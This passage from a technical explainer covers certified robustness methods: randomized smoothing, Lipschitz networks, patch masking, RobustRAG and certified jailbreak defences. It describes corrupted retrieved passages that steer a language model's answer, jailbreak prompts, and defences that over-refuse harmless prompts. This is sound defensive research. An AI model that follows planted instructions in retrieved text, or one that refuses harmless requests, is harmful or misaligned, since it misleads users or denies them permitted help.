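Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, estimate them from a sample:

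1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent class, A, as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for A.
3. Compute a lower bound p_A on the true probability of A that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If p_A is above 1/2, return A and a certified radius. Otherwise abstain.

Step 2 needs fresh copies because a class that won the first round partly by luck would have an inflated share there.

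The certified radius is

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where p_B is an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. The procedure sets p_B = 1 − p_A, which simplifies the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. This calculation uses the true probabilities. When p_A is estimated from votes, a lower bound replaces it and the radius shrinks. If A gets 90,000 of 100,000 votes, the lower bound is about 0.897 and the radius 0.63. If A gets 90 of 100, the bound is about 0.78 and the radius 0.38.

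A user who wants an answer without a radius needs far fewer votes. With 100 votes, Cohen and colleagues classified an ImageNet photograph in 0.15 seconds, while certifying one took 110 seconds. The system abstains if the winning class's lead could be due to chance, which happened for 12% of photographs with 100 votes and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can cause more abstentions with a change just shorter than R that leaves the right class barely ahead.

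Voting over noisy copies helps because the vote shares of a smoothed classifier change slowly as the input changes, whatever the base classifier does. The method resembles a repetition code, but in a repetition code the channel damages each repeated bit separately. Here, every noisy copy contains the attacker's whole change, so voting can't average it out.

### Why the radius holds

Suppose there are two classes, and f labels 90% of the noisy copies of x as "cat". The copies form a round cloud centred on x, and a perturbation δ moves the whole cloud. The number of "cat" votes lost depends on where the inputs that f labels "cat" lie, which nobody knows for a large network. The proof therefore assumes the worst possible arrangement of those inputs.

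1. At any point, compare the density of the moved cloud with that of the original one. The ratio depends only on how far the point lies in the direction of δ, and it grows in that direction.
2. Among all regions that contain 90% of the original cloud, the one that contains the least of the moved cloud therefore consists of all points up to some cutoff in the direction of δ. Statisticians know this argument as the Neyman–Pearson lemma.
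3. The cutoff lies σΦ⁻¹(0.9) beyond x, or 0.64 when σ = 0.5.
4. The centre of the moved cloud is closer to the cutoff by the length of δ, so the region still contains a share of Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) − ‖δ‖/σ). This is more than half as long as δ is shorter than 0.64.

The worst base classifier is thus a linear one whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. The linear classifier with 150,528 inputs discussed earlier had a margin of 1, and noise with σ = 0.3 flipped its answer about 4 times in 10,000. The formula gives a radius of 0.3 × 3.33 = 1, exactly the margin. The vote shares alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, though a particular network may withstand larger perturbations.

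The proof assumes nothing about f, so it applies to networks of any size and design. But it does require counting every noisy copy. Some systems discard copies on which the model isn't confident, and *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that the usual formula can then certify too large a radius.

In an example from Khilji and colleagues, the input is a single number and σ is 1. The filter discards all copies between −1 and 1. Copies below −1 vote for one class and copies above 1 vote for the other. For the input −0.1, 18.4% of all copies fall below −1 and 13.6% fall above 1, so the first class gets 57.6% of the remaining votes. Using that share in the formula gives a radius of 0.19, which is too large because the classes tie at 0 and a change slightly larger than 0.1 alters the answer. Using shares of all copies gives the correct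 radius, ½ × (−0.9 + 1.1) = 0.1. Khilji and colleagues also found inputs whose label changed inside the wrongly computed radius of a published system.

### The limit set by the number of votes

Certifying a large radius requires showing that the winning share is very close to 1, and the number of votes limits how close it can be shown to be. If all n votes agree, the lower bound on the winning share at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/n). For 100,000 votes this is 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.8. The certified radius is then at most 3.8σ, even if f gives the same answer for every input, which makes the true radius infinite.

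| Unanimous votes | Largest certified radius | With σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 2.17 |

Each tenfold increase in votes raises the largest certifiable radius by less than the one before, so in practice a larger radius requires more noise. The 2019 paper's summary lists 19% certified accuracy at radius 2.0 with σ = 0.5, which is likely an error because 100,000 votes at that noise level can't certify a radius above 1.91. The figure probably belongs to σ = 1.0.

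### Certified accuracy and its price

A network trained only on clean pictures usually fails on noisy ones, so Cohen and colleagues trained the base classifier on noisy pictures. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that smoothing networks trained only on clean pictures, with σ = 0.5, gave an accuracy of 8.4% on unperturbed CIFAR-10 pictures and 0.4% on ImageNet.

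Denoised smoothing, introduced in 2020, removes the noise from each copy before an existing classifier labels it. The denoiser and the classifier together count as the base classifier f, so the proof still applies. A 2022 version uses a diffusion model as the denoiser and runs it for only one step, because running many steps for every copy would be slow and would let errors build up.

These are certified accuracies (%) on ImageNet at different ℓ2 radii. All rows except the first come from *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025), which used 10,000 votes per picture.

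| Method | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noisy pictures (2019), best σ for each radius | 44–67 | 49 | 37 | not given | 19 |
| Diffusion denoiser, σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| Diffusion denoiser, σ = 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Noise chosen for each picture | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

A change of length 1.0 could alter 1,000 of the 150,528 colour values by about 8 levels each on a scale of 0 to 255, or a single value from 0 to 255.

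The diffusion denoiser raised certified accuracy by about 15 percentage points at radii 0.5 and 1.0. Part of this gain probably comes from the classifier, which has 305 million parameters and is much larger than the network used in 2019. The denoiser has another 552 million parameters.

On CIFAR-10, Lin and colleagues measured 41.4% at radius 0.5 and 21.8% at radius 1.0 for the 2019 method with σ = 0.5. The diffusion denoiser reaches 57.0% and 28.6% with the better noise level for each radius.

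More noise allows larger certified radii but hides more of each image. In the same tests on CIFAR-10, raising σ from 0.25 to 0.5 and then to 1.0 lowered clean accuracy from 86.6% to 73.5% and then to 48.0%. A designer who wants certificates at radius 2.0 must therefore accept misclassifying about half of the unperturbed images.

Denoisers also leave errors behind. If n is the true noise in units of σ and n̂ is the denoiser's estimate, the restored image is x + σ(n − n̂), which may be unlike anything in the classifier's training data. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, search for the noise that makes these errors most harmful and train the classifier on the results. They report higher certified accuracy than earlier methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

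### Choosing the noise for each picture

Some pictures remain recognisable under heavy noise and others don't, so a single noise level σ works well for few of them. Sun and colleagues use a second network to set σ for each picture. This adds a weakness, because a perturbation might change σ, and the proof doesn't cover comparisons between votes taken at two noise levels.

They solve this by smoothing the second network as well. If its choice of σ provably stays the same within radius R_σ, and the classifier's output at that σ provably stays the same within R_c, then the whole system's output stays the same within the smaller of the two radii. For R_σ = 0.9 and R_c = 1.2, the certified radius is 0.9. The two certificates' error probabilities add up, so each is allowed half of the permitted 0.1%.

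On ImageNet, the paper reports relative gains of 8.6% at radius 0.5 and 17.1% at radius 1.0 over an earlier method that also varies the noise. However, the new method scores about four points lower at both radii than a diffusion denoiser with σ fixed at 0.5. It does certify 17% of photographs at radius 2.0, where the fixed version must score zero because 10,000 votes can't certify a radius above 1.6. On CIFAR-10, a certificate takes 22.6 seconds instead of 14.1.

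The amount of noise can also differ between the pixels of one image. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the noise in coordinate i by a factor sᵢ, and certifies every change δ for which the vector with coordinates δᵢ/sᵢ has length at most R. With two coordinates, factors of 1 and 2, and R = 0.5, the certified region extends 0.5 along the first coordinate and 1.0 along the second. The guaranteed ℓ2 radius is still 0.5, because an attacker can choose the direction with the smaller limit.

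Lin and colleagues list a certified accuracy of 74.0% for this method on CIFAR-10 at radius 1.0, compared with 28.6% for the diffusion denoiser. Hong and colleagues give a proof that their certificates are sound, but a gain this large needs independent confirmation. If a network sets the factors separately for each picture, the proof must also show that a perturbation cannot change them.

*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports certificates at radius 2.0 with σ = 0.25 for 8.5% of CIFAR-10 pictures. That radius is 8σ, which would take about 10¹⁶ unanimous votes under the ordinary formula, so these certificates would also need some justification beyond vote counts. At radius 1.5 on ImageNet, the paper reports 32.7% and claims that this beats all its baselines, although the diffusion denoiser in the table above has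 34.8%.

### Cheaper certificates

Certifying all 50,000 ImageNet test photographs with 100,000 votes each takes over 1,500 hours on a graphics card, according to *RRISE* (2026). The paper trains a second network to predict the vote shares directly, then calibrates its predictions once on other examples so that the resulting radii are valid with high probability.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace the full certificate with a quick test, such as whether the model's confidence exceeds a threshold. They use calibration examples to set the threshold so that, on average, the test wrongly approves at most a chosen share of future inputs. An approval is wrong if the perturbation has changed the output.

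In a comparison on ImageNet at radius 0.14, with the share of wrong approvals limited to 5%, ordinary smoothing ran the model 2,000 times per photograph and certified 70.1% of the photographs. The quick test approved 56.1% with 51 runs each, 50 of them to choose the label by vote. Using the full certificate whenever the quick test did not approve one raised the share to 72.4%, with an average of 829 runs per photograph.

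The saving comes from a weaker guarantee. An ordinary certificate has at most a small chance of being wrong for each input, while the 5% limit applies only to the average across inputs. A system that identifies medicines could stay within that limit and still wrongly approve every attacked picture of one rare product.

Lin and colleagues approximate the network by a linear function near the input, calculate how noise would spread its scores, and sample from the resulting distribution instead of running the network on noisy copies. This takes 10.8 seconds per ImageNet photograph rather than 123.5, and they report 58.2% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 without training on noisy pictures.

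However, the paper's comparison suggests that these certificates don't describe the smoothed classifier. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, voting over actual noisy copies classifies 8.4% of clean pictures correctly, while the approximation gives 85.4%. The radius formula applies to the probabilities that real noisy copies would produce, so an approximation this inaccurate can't provide a valid p_A. The paper's error bound assumes that the noise barely spreads the scores.

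### Small changes to every pixel

Smoothing with Gaussian noise certifies an ℓ2 radius, but most attacks on images use an ℓ∞ limit. A change of up to ε in each of d numbers has an ℓ2 length of up to ε√d, so an ℓ2 radius of R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, √d is 388. The ℓ2 radius of 0.64 from the example therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of 0.00165, or about 0.4/255, which is one-nineteenth of the usual limit of 8/255.

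Certifying 8/255 on such a picture would take an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, that radius requires a σ of about 3.2, more than three times the difference between black and white.

Other kinds of noise don't obviously help. Hong and colleagues list one with density proportional to exp(−‖z‖∞/λ), which certifies an ℓ∞ radius of λ log(1/(2(1 − p_A))). Although this formula doesn't include the input dimension d, the typical size of the noise in each coordinate is proportional to dλ. Keeping its standard deviation at 0.5 therefore requires a tiny λ, and for p_A = 0.9 the certified radius falls to about 0.002/255, far worse than with Gaussian noise. Blum and others argued in 2020 that random smoothing might be unable to certify ℓ∞ robustness for high-dimensional images.

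Cohen and colleagues point out that larger pictures also tolerate more noise. Averaging each block of 4 × 4 pixels turns a 224 × 224 picture into a 56 × 56 one and reduces independent noise to a quarter. The larger picture can therefore tolerate four times as much noise, which offsets the fourfold increase in √d. This keeps the ℓ∞ radius from shrinking as resolution rises, but only if the classifier doesn't need the fine detail.

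The barrier matters less for small pictures. On CIFAR-10, √d is 55, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers every change of up to 2/255. The diffusion denoiser's certified accuracy at that radius is 57.0%, not far below the 62.84% that Zhang and Sun cite as the best earlier result for changes of up to 2/255. Covering 8/255 takes a radius of 1.74, and the method that chooses noise for each picture certifies only 8.8% at 1.75. The record robust accuracy at 8/255 is 73.71%, though the true gap may be smaller, because certified accuracy is a lower bound on a model's true robustness and measured robust accuracy is an upper bound.

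### Proofs without random votes

Deterministic methods prove a result about the network itself, with no risk of error from an unlucky sample. Exact verification determines whether any allowed change alters the output, usually by expressing the network as a large system of constraints. When Cohen and colleagues reviewed these methods in 2019, none had handled networks with more than about 100,000 activations, the intermediate values a network computes.

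Faster methods calculate a range for every activation, layer by layer. These ranges always contain the true values but can be too wide. Suppose a pixel lies between 0.2 and 0.4, two neurons copy it, and a third subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0, but a method that treats the copies separately gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors grow through the layers, so the method may fail to certify a safe input.

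Another approach is to build the network so that its score can't change quickly. If changing the input by a distance r can move the score f(x) by at most Kr, where K is called a Lipschitz constant, the answer of a two-class network stays the same within a radius of |f(x)|/K. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a valid K for the whole network, but it may be far too large. For example, one layer could double the first coordinate and halve the second, and the next could do the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged, so their true constant is 1. Using the product would make the certified radius a quarter of the true one.

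Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, avoid this loss with orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length and therefore have a constant of exactly 1. They also replace convolutions, the usual way to combine neighbouring pixels, with shifts of the picture. They prove that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it is such a shift, with or without a change of sign. Most earlier networks of this type had at most 32 million parameters. Hu and colleagues trained some with one to two billion and improved certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% at radius 1.

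| Approach | What it proves | Largest networks mentioned here | Cost per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact verification | Whether any allowed change alters the output | About 100,000 activations (2019) | A search that can take very long |
| Lipschitz-bounded network | No change within the radius alters the output | 1–2 billion parameters | One run |
| Randomized smoothing | The same for the majority vote, with 99.9% confidence | 857 million parameters, with no limit in principle | 10,000 to 100,000 runs |

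The confidence level applies to each picture separately. Among 50,000 certificates, up to 50 could be expected to be wrong.

Zargarbashi and colleagues report that on ImageNet at radius 0.14, smoothing reaches a certified accuracy of 56.1% with 2,000 runs, while a Lipschitz-bounded network from 2023 reaches 35.0% with one run. The two methods use different networks, and *LipNeXt* has since improved on Lipschitz-bounded networks of that generation, so the gap may now be smaller. Smoothing suits a designer who wants to keep an existing large model and has enough compute for the votes. A Lipschitz-bounded network has to be trained for the purpose, but it then certifies every answer with almost no extra computation.

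### Certified answers that are wrong

In use, a system receives only the perturbed input x', not the original x, but it can still compute a certified radius around x'. If this radius is larger than the perturbation, x lies within it, so the system's answer for x' is the one it would have given for x. That answer is the intended output only if the system would have been right about x.

A certified label can still be wrong. In the comparison at radius 0.14, smoothing certified 70.1% of the photographs, but only 56.1% were both certified and correctly classified, so one certificate in five guaranteed a wrong label. Even a correct label for x can be wrong for x' if the perturbation changes what the picture shows, as happened with the certified digit classifier described earlier.

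A certificate also applies only to perturbations within its specified set. On a 224 × 224 pixel picture, changing every colour value by 32/255, the limit used for the Roaccutane photograph, produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 48.7. That is about 25 times the largest radius that 100,000 votes can certify at σ = 0.5. Gaussian noise also has no direct equivalent for text, because letters are discrete symbols rather than numerical values.

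## Voting over parts of the input

When a system votes over noisy copies of an input, every copy contains the attacker's whole change. But some attacks change only part of the input, such as by placing a sticker on a road sign or forging one document out of ten. The system can then process the parts separately, so that most of the votes come from parts the attacker didn't change.

Suppose a system reads ten documents about Roaccutane one at a time, takes an answer from each, and counts 7 votes to 3 that the medicine is unsafe in pregnancy. An attacker who rewrites one document can change a right vote to a wrong one, making the result 6 to 4. Rewriting two can produce a 5–5 tie. In general, a lead of L votes withstands e corrupted documents whenever 2e < L, because each corrupted document can move one vote from the winner to the runner-up. A tenfold repetition code corrects four errors, but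 three of these documents were wrong before the attack, so the vote can withstand only one more. This limit is the same whatever the attacker writes in the corrupted document.

### Masking a patch on an image

A patch attack can change one region of a picture in any way. An attacker can print the patch and stick it on a real object. Turning a 32 × 32 pixel patch from black to white changes the picture by an ℓ2 distance of 55, far beyond the certified radii given earlier for Gaussian noise.

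Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, protect an existing classifier by covering parts of the picture with blank masks. Their method, double masking, works as follows:

1. Classify the picture once with each mask from a fixed set. The masks must lie so close together that at least one covers the whole patch, wherever it is.
2. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
3. Otherwise, take each mask whose answer differs from the most common one. Keep it in place, add every mask from the set as a second mask, and classify again. If all these answers agree, return that answer.
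4. If no minority answer passes this test, return the most common one.

A simple majority vote would not work here. Suppose a patch makes the classifier mistake a dog for a cat, and only one of 36 masks covers the patch. The first round then gives 35 votes for "cat" and one for "dog". But in the image that gave "dog", the first mask already covers the patch, so the classifier still answers "dog" with each of the 36 second masks, and the system returns "dog".

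The guarantee holds if the classifier labels the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks. With 36 masks, this means 630 pairs and 36 single masks. A wrong answer then can't get through at any step:

- It can't be unanimous in step 2, because the mask that covers the patch gives the right answer.
- It can't pass step 3, because one of the second masks covers the patch and gives the right answer, which breaks the agreement.
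- The system can't return it in step 4. If the most common answer is wrong, the right one is in the minority and passes step 3.

A mask is like an erasure in an error-correcting code. To handle one patch, the classifier has to tolerate two masks, and to handle K patches it has to tolerate 2K masks, just as correcting one error requires the same code distance as correcting two erasures.

The masks have to be larger than the patch. If the patch is p pixels wide and neighbouring masks start s pixels apart, the patch can begin up to s − 1 pixels after the start of a mask. It fits under that mask only if the mask's width m satisfies

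m ≥ p + s − 1.

For a 224-pixel picture, a 32-pixel patch and six mask positions in each direction, s is 33 and m is 64. Each mask then hides about 8% of the picture, four times the area of the patch. Using fewer masks would reduce computing time, but each would have to hide more of the picture.

With a vision transformer, a common type of image network, PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly, less than one point below the undefended network. Its certified accuracy falls as the patch grows:

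| Square patch, share of the picture | Certified accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| 1% | 66.4% |
| 2% | 62.1% |
| 3% | 59.0% |
| 8% | 46.1% |
| 25% | 20.5% |

The best earlier method certified 26.0% at a patch size of 2%. Checking the condition requires the clean picture and its correct label. Researchers have both for a test set, but a deployed system doesn't.

The defender also has to assume a size, shape and number of patches. If the real patch is larger than assumed, it may not fit under any single mask, and the guarantee no longer applies. Preparing for more kinds of patch lowers certified accuracy. Xiang and colleagues certified 68.2% of 500 test photographs against any square covering 1% of the picture, but only 49.8% against any rectangle of that area. They certified 45.8% against two 1% squares, compared with 63.2% against a single 2% square.

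An earlier masking defence, Minority Reports, only detects patches. With the same masks it certified up to 74.3% at a patch size of 2%, but an attacker can make it reject every picture. Later work extends double masking. *PatchCURE* (2023) can apply the masks to values inside the network, so the earlier layers need to run only once. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) adapts the method to pictures with several labels and calls PatchCleanser the state of the art for single-label pictures.

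### Reading retrieved documents separately

Many AI systems search for documents and add them to a language model's prompt, a practice called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Normally the model reads all the documents together, so a single corrupted one can determine the answer. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) added one passage with hidden instructions to the ten that a system retrieved. With Llama-2-7B, the system gave the attacker's chosen answer to 97% of the questions.

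The RobustRAG defence has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. For multiple-choice questions, it takes a majority vote. A search engine that returns a fixed number of passages drops its lowest-ranked passage when an attacker adds one, so the certificate counts only the passages that would remain. If k' passages are corrupted, the leading answer must be ahead by more than k' votes among the remaining passages. In the 7–3 example, losing one right vote leaves 6 to 3, a lead of three, which is enough for one corrupted passage. Losing two leaves 5 to 3, which is too small a lead for two corrupted passages.

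Free-form answers are harder to count because a program that compares strings would treat "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" as votes for different answers, even though they mean the same thing. RobustRAG has two methods for handling this.

One way to vote is to count keywords. The system extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, drops the rare ones and has the model write a final answer from the rest. With ten answers, a keyword is kept only if at least two contain it. If nine clean passages produce "Everest" and a corrupted one produces "Fuji", "Fuji" is dropped. The attacker can still keep a keyword that appears in exactly one clean answer by repeating it in a corrupted one. A question is certified if the final answer is right for every combination of keywords the attacker could control. If there are more than 15 such keywords, the combinations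 are not tried and the question counts as not certified.

The other method combines the passages while the model writes. For each possible next word, the system adds up the probabilities the model gives it after reading each passage. A corrupted passage can add at most 1 to any word's total. If one word leads by more than 1 among the nine honest passages, a single corrupted passage can't change which word wins. For long answers, when no word has a clear lead, the system uses the word the model would write without any documents, which the attacker can't influence.

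These are some of the results with one corrupted passage out of ten. A language model scored the biographies on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Task | Model and method | Without attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Mistral-7B, majority vote | 81% | 71% |
| Short answers, recent news | Mistral-7B, keywords | 71% | 38% |
| Short answers, general questions | Llama-2-7B, word by word | 53% | 36% |
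| Short biographies | Mistral-7B, word by word | 63.4 | 51.2 |

Certified accuracy is much closer to ordinary accuracy for multiple-choice questions, where the votes are easy to count. Even without an attack, the defence lowers the score on biographies by 15 points from the ordinary system's 78.4. Each question-answering figure comes from only 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

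In tests with two existing attacks, the keyword method answered 72% of the news questions correctly, compared with the 38% it could certify. Neither attack was designed to defeat the vote, so the worst-case accuracy is between 38% and 72%.

*PRA-RAG* (2026) combines results from several overlapping subsets of the retrieved texts. By default, it retrieves eight texts and samples subsets of three. If one text is poisoned, a random subset has a 62.5% chance of excluding it. If two are poisoned, the chance of excluding both falls to 36%. Larger subsets give the model more context but are less likely to exclude every poisoned text.

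### Keeping a random part of a text

Random subsets also work within a single text, where the edits could be anywhere. In ablation-based smoothing, the system keeps a random selection of the tokens (words or pieces of words), hides the rest and classifies what remains. It does this many times and returns the most frequent label.

Suppose a text has 100 tokens, the system keeps 10 and an attacker has replaced 5. The probability that the system keeps none of the replaced tokens is

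ρ = C(95, 10)/C(100, 10) = (90 × 89 × 88 × 87 × 86)/(100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.584.

The second fraction comes from placing the five replaced tokens one by one among the 90 hidden positions. A certificate for two labels, A and B, follows in three steps:

1. Choose the same positions in the original text and in the edited one. With probability 0.584 the selection contains no edited token, so the two shortened texts are identical and get the same label.
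2. In the remaining 41.6% of selections, the attacker might change every vote from A to B. The share of A therefore falls by at most 0.416.
3. A still wins if its share stays above one half, so its original share must be above 0.5 + 0.416 = 0.916.

In general, the share of A must be above 3/2 − ρ. No share can exceed 1, so a certificate is possible only if ρ is above one half. With 10 of 100 tokens kept, ρ is 0.52 for six edits and 0.47 for seven, so even a unanimous vote can't certify more than six edits. With half the tokens kept, a single edit brings ρ down to one half, so the method can't certify any edits.

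### Deleting words at random

Hiding tokens certifies robustness only to substitutions, because an inserted or missing word shifts the position of every later word. Deletion-based smoothing removes words and closes the gaps, so texts of different lengths can turn into the same shorter text. For example, "lock the back door" and "please lock the back door" can both become "lock door".

If the system deletes each word with probability 0.9 and the attacker has inserted five words, all five are deleted with probability 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. The remaining words are then a random part of the original input, so A keeps at least 0.59 of its original share. A therefore needs an original share of about 0.85 to stay above one half. The required share is about 0.91 for five substitutions, by the same argument as for hidden tokens, and about 0.70 for five deletions.

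A long review can lose a larger share of its words than a short one and still make sense, so *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed deletion rate with one that rises with the length of the text. For example, if the rate is 90% for a text of average length, 200 words, about 20 words remain. A 400-word text gets a rate of 95%, which also leaves about 20. At that rate, a unanimous vote could certify up to 13 substitutions, compared with 6 at 90%. Texts shorter than the average keep the 90% rate.

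An attacker who inserts or removes words now also changes the deletion rate, so the certificate must compare votes taken at two rates. Huang and colleagues bound the winning label's new share of the vote by assuming the worst possible classifier that fits the observed votes. They then check every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions up to a given total.

Tests of the method used RoBERTa, a language model often used for classification, on restaurant and film reviews, spam and unreliable news. Compared with a fixed rate, the method raised the average certified radius by more than 50% and lowered accuracy on unedited texts by at most 2%. It also raised the number of texts that a typical certificate covers by up to 30 orders of magnitude. An increase of that size amounts to only about four or five more edits, because replacing one more word in a 200-word text with any of 50,000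 others multiplies the number of possible texts by up to 10 million.

These certificates protect a class label, such as "spam". Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is only a stand-in for similarity of meaning.

### Votes on whether a language model should refuse

For language models, most methods of this kind target jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with a harmful request. SmoothLLM, an early defence, randomly changes characters in several copies of the prompt and combines the responses. Erase-and-check, also early, removes different sets of tokens from the prompt and runs a safety filter on each shortened version. If an attacker has added no more tokens than the method can remove, one of these versions is the original harmful request, which the filter should catch. Both methods tend to refuse harmless prompts, according to Lin, Niu and colleagues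 (2026) in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, apply ablation to the user's prompt and leave the system's instructions intact. The vote decides only whether to refuse or comply, so a certificate does not cover the content of an answer. They trained Llama-3-8B to recognise harmful requests from incomplete prompts. They report that, with 70% of the tokens kept, the success rate of a gradient-guided attack fell from 84.2% to 1.2%.

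They also report that half of the prompts had a certified radius of at least 8 token edits in this setting, but their proof doesn't support this. For vote shares p_A and p_B, the proof arrives at the condition

p_A − p_B > 2 − 2ρ,

which is the same as the one derived above. The printed theorem and the algorithm use 1 − 2ρ instead, which is much easier to satisfy.

A small example shows that the printed condition is wrong. Suppose the system keeps 70 of 100 tokens in each shortened prompt, and 90% of the votes are for refusal. For one edit, ρ is 0.3, so the printed condition requires a lead above 0.4. The actual lead is 0.8, so the condition is met. But the edited token appears in 70% of the shortened prompts, and if the model complies whenever it appears, refusals can fall from 90% to 20%.

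The table compares the reported radii with the largest radii the proof allows, even for a unanimous vote. The last column gives the model's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Tokens kept | Reported median radius | Largest radius the proof allows | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 20% | 24 | 3 | 48.6% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
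| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |
| 90% | 1 | 0 | 68.3% |

A valid certificate therefore requires hiding more than half of the prompt, which makes the model much worse at ordinary questions. Certifying six edits lowers its accuracy to 34.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The proof compares only prompts of equal length, so it doesn't cover the common attack of adding a string of tokens to the end of a request. The low success rate of the attacks is evidence that doesn't depend on the theorem, but a stronger attack could succeed more often.

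Lin and colleagues make a different kind of guarantee. Their system randomly changes several copies of the prompt, repairs each copy by correcting the spelling or paraphrasing it, and refuses if at least half of the responses are refusals. If each copy independently leads to a refusal with probability α, N copies lead to a refusal overall with probability at least 1 − ε whenever

α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε)/(2N)).

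With 100 copies and ε = 0.01, α has to be at least 0.65. A designer can use this bound to work out how much voting helps once most copies already lead to a refusal, but not how many edits an attacker would need to push α below that level. If an attack lowers α to 0.4, adding more votes makes the wrong decision more likely.

### When the parts don't contain the answer

Voting over parts requires most parts to contain enough information for the right answer. Some questions need facts from several documents. For example, one document may name the company that makes a medicine, and another may say which country that company is based in. A model that reads each document separately can't tell where the medicine's maker is based, so neither document produces a useful vote. Xiang and colleagues leave such questions to future work and suggest splitting them into simpler ones.

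Reading documents in small groups helps, but it leaves fewer votes. With ten passages in groups of three, there are only four groups, so one corrupted passage can control a quarter of the vote. In one test, this grouping removed a seven-point loss of accuracy on unattacked questions but lowered certified accuracy.

The opposite problem occurs when a single word determines the intended output. If a system keeps 10% of the tokens, any one word is missing from 90% of the shortened texts, so changing it can shift an output's share of the vote by at most 10 percentage points. This protects the result against a planted word, but the system can also hardly react when someone changes "lock" to "unlock" on purpose.

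The same difficulty may affect the detection of harmful requests. Cheng and colleagues report weaker results for requests about chemical synthesis than for requests about self-harm, and suggest that hiding technical keywords makes the intent harder to recognise. In images, a mask of 64 × 64 pixels can completely hide a small object, and a classifier can then satisfy the two-mask condition only by using the background.

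All these guarantees also assume a limit on how many parts the attacker controls. RobustRAG's certified accuracy falls to zero when five of ten passages are corrupted. One person could exceed the limit by getting five pages into the top ten search results. Xiang and colleagues consider this unlikely with a trusted search engine, but they recommend adding defences that remove corrupted passages before the vote.

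## Typing errors, noise and other natural perturbations in deployed systems

Every guarantee described so far assumes that the perturbation is limited in some way, such as in its length or the number of changed words. Errors from typists, cameras and microphones can exceed any such limit. Many natural changes are very large by these measures but leave the intended output the same, so researchers mostly study them by experiment.

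### Large changes with the same right answer

Suppose a wrong exposure setting raises every colour value in a 224 × 224 pixel picture of an animal by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. A person still sees the same animal. The ℓ∞ distance is 25.5/255, about three times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. The ℓ2 distance is 0.1 × 388 = 38.8, about 20 times the largest radius that randomized smoothing can certify with 100,000 votes at σ = 0.5.

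Sound and text can also change greatly in form while keeping their meaning. At 16,000 samples per second, delaying a recording by one millisecond shifts it by 16 samples and changes nearly every number in it, but the spoken words stay the same. Two questions about a medicine, "Is it safe during pregnancy?" and "Can I take this while pregnant?", have no words in common but have the same answer.

Enlarging the perturbation set doesn't solve the problem, because a radius large enough to include the brighter picture would also include pictures of other things, like the pineapple that replaced a goldfinch in an earlier example.

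For natural perturbations, the useful quantity is the probability of a right answer,

Pr[ f(T(x)) = y ],

where T is a change drawn at random from those that users or sensors actually make. Unlike the designer in Shannon's model, nobody knows the distribution of T for a deployed system, and it can shift, for instance when users move from keyboards to phones. Test results therefore depend heavily on which changes the researchers decided to generate.

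### Images and speech

For images, researchers usually test a model on a list of corruptions and average its accuracy over them. ImageNet-C, an early test of this kind from 2019, applies 15 corruptions, including blur, snow and fog, at five strengths each. The average can hide a serious weakness, since a model that is right 80% of the time under 14 corruptions and 20% of the time in fog still averages 76%. Developers can also raise the score by training on similar corruptions, but the higher score doesn't show how the model handles a corruption missing from the list.

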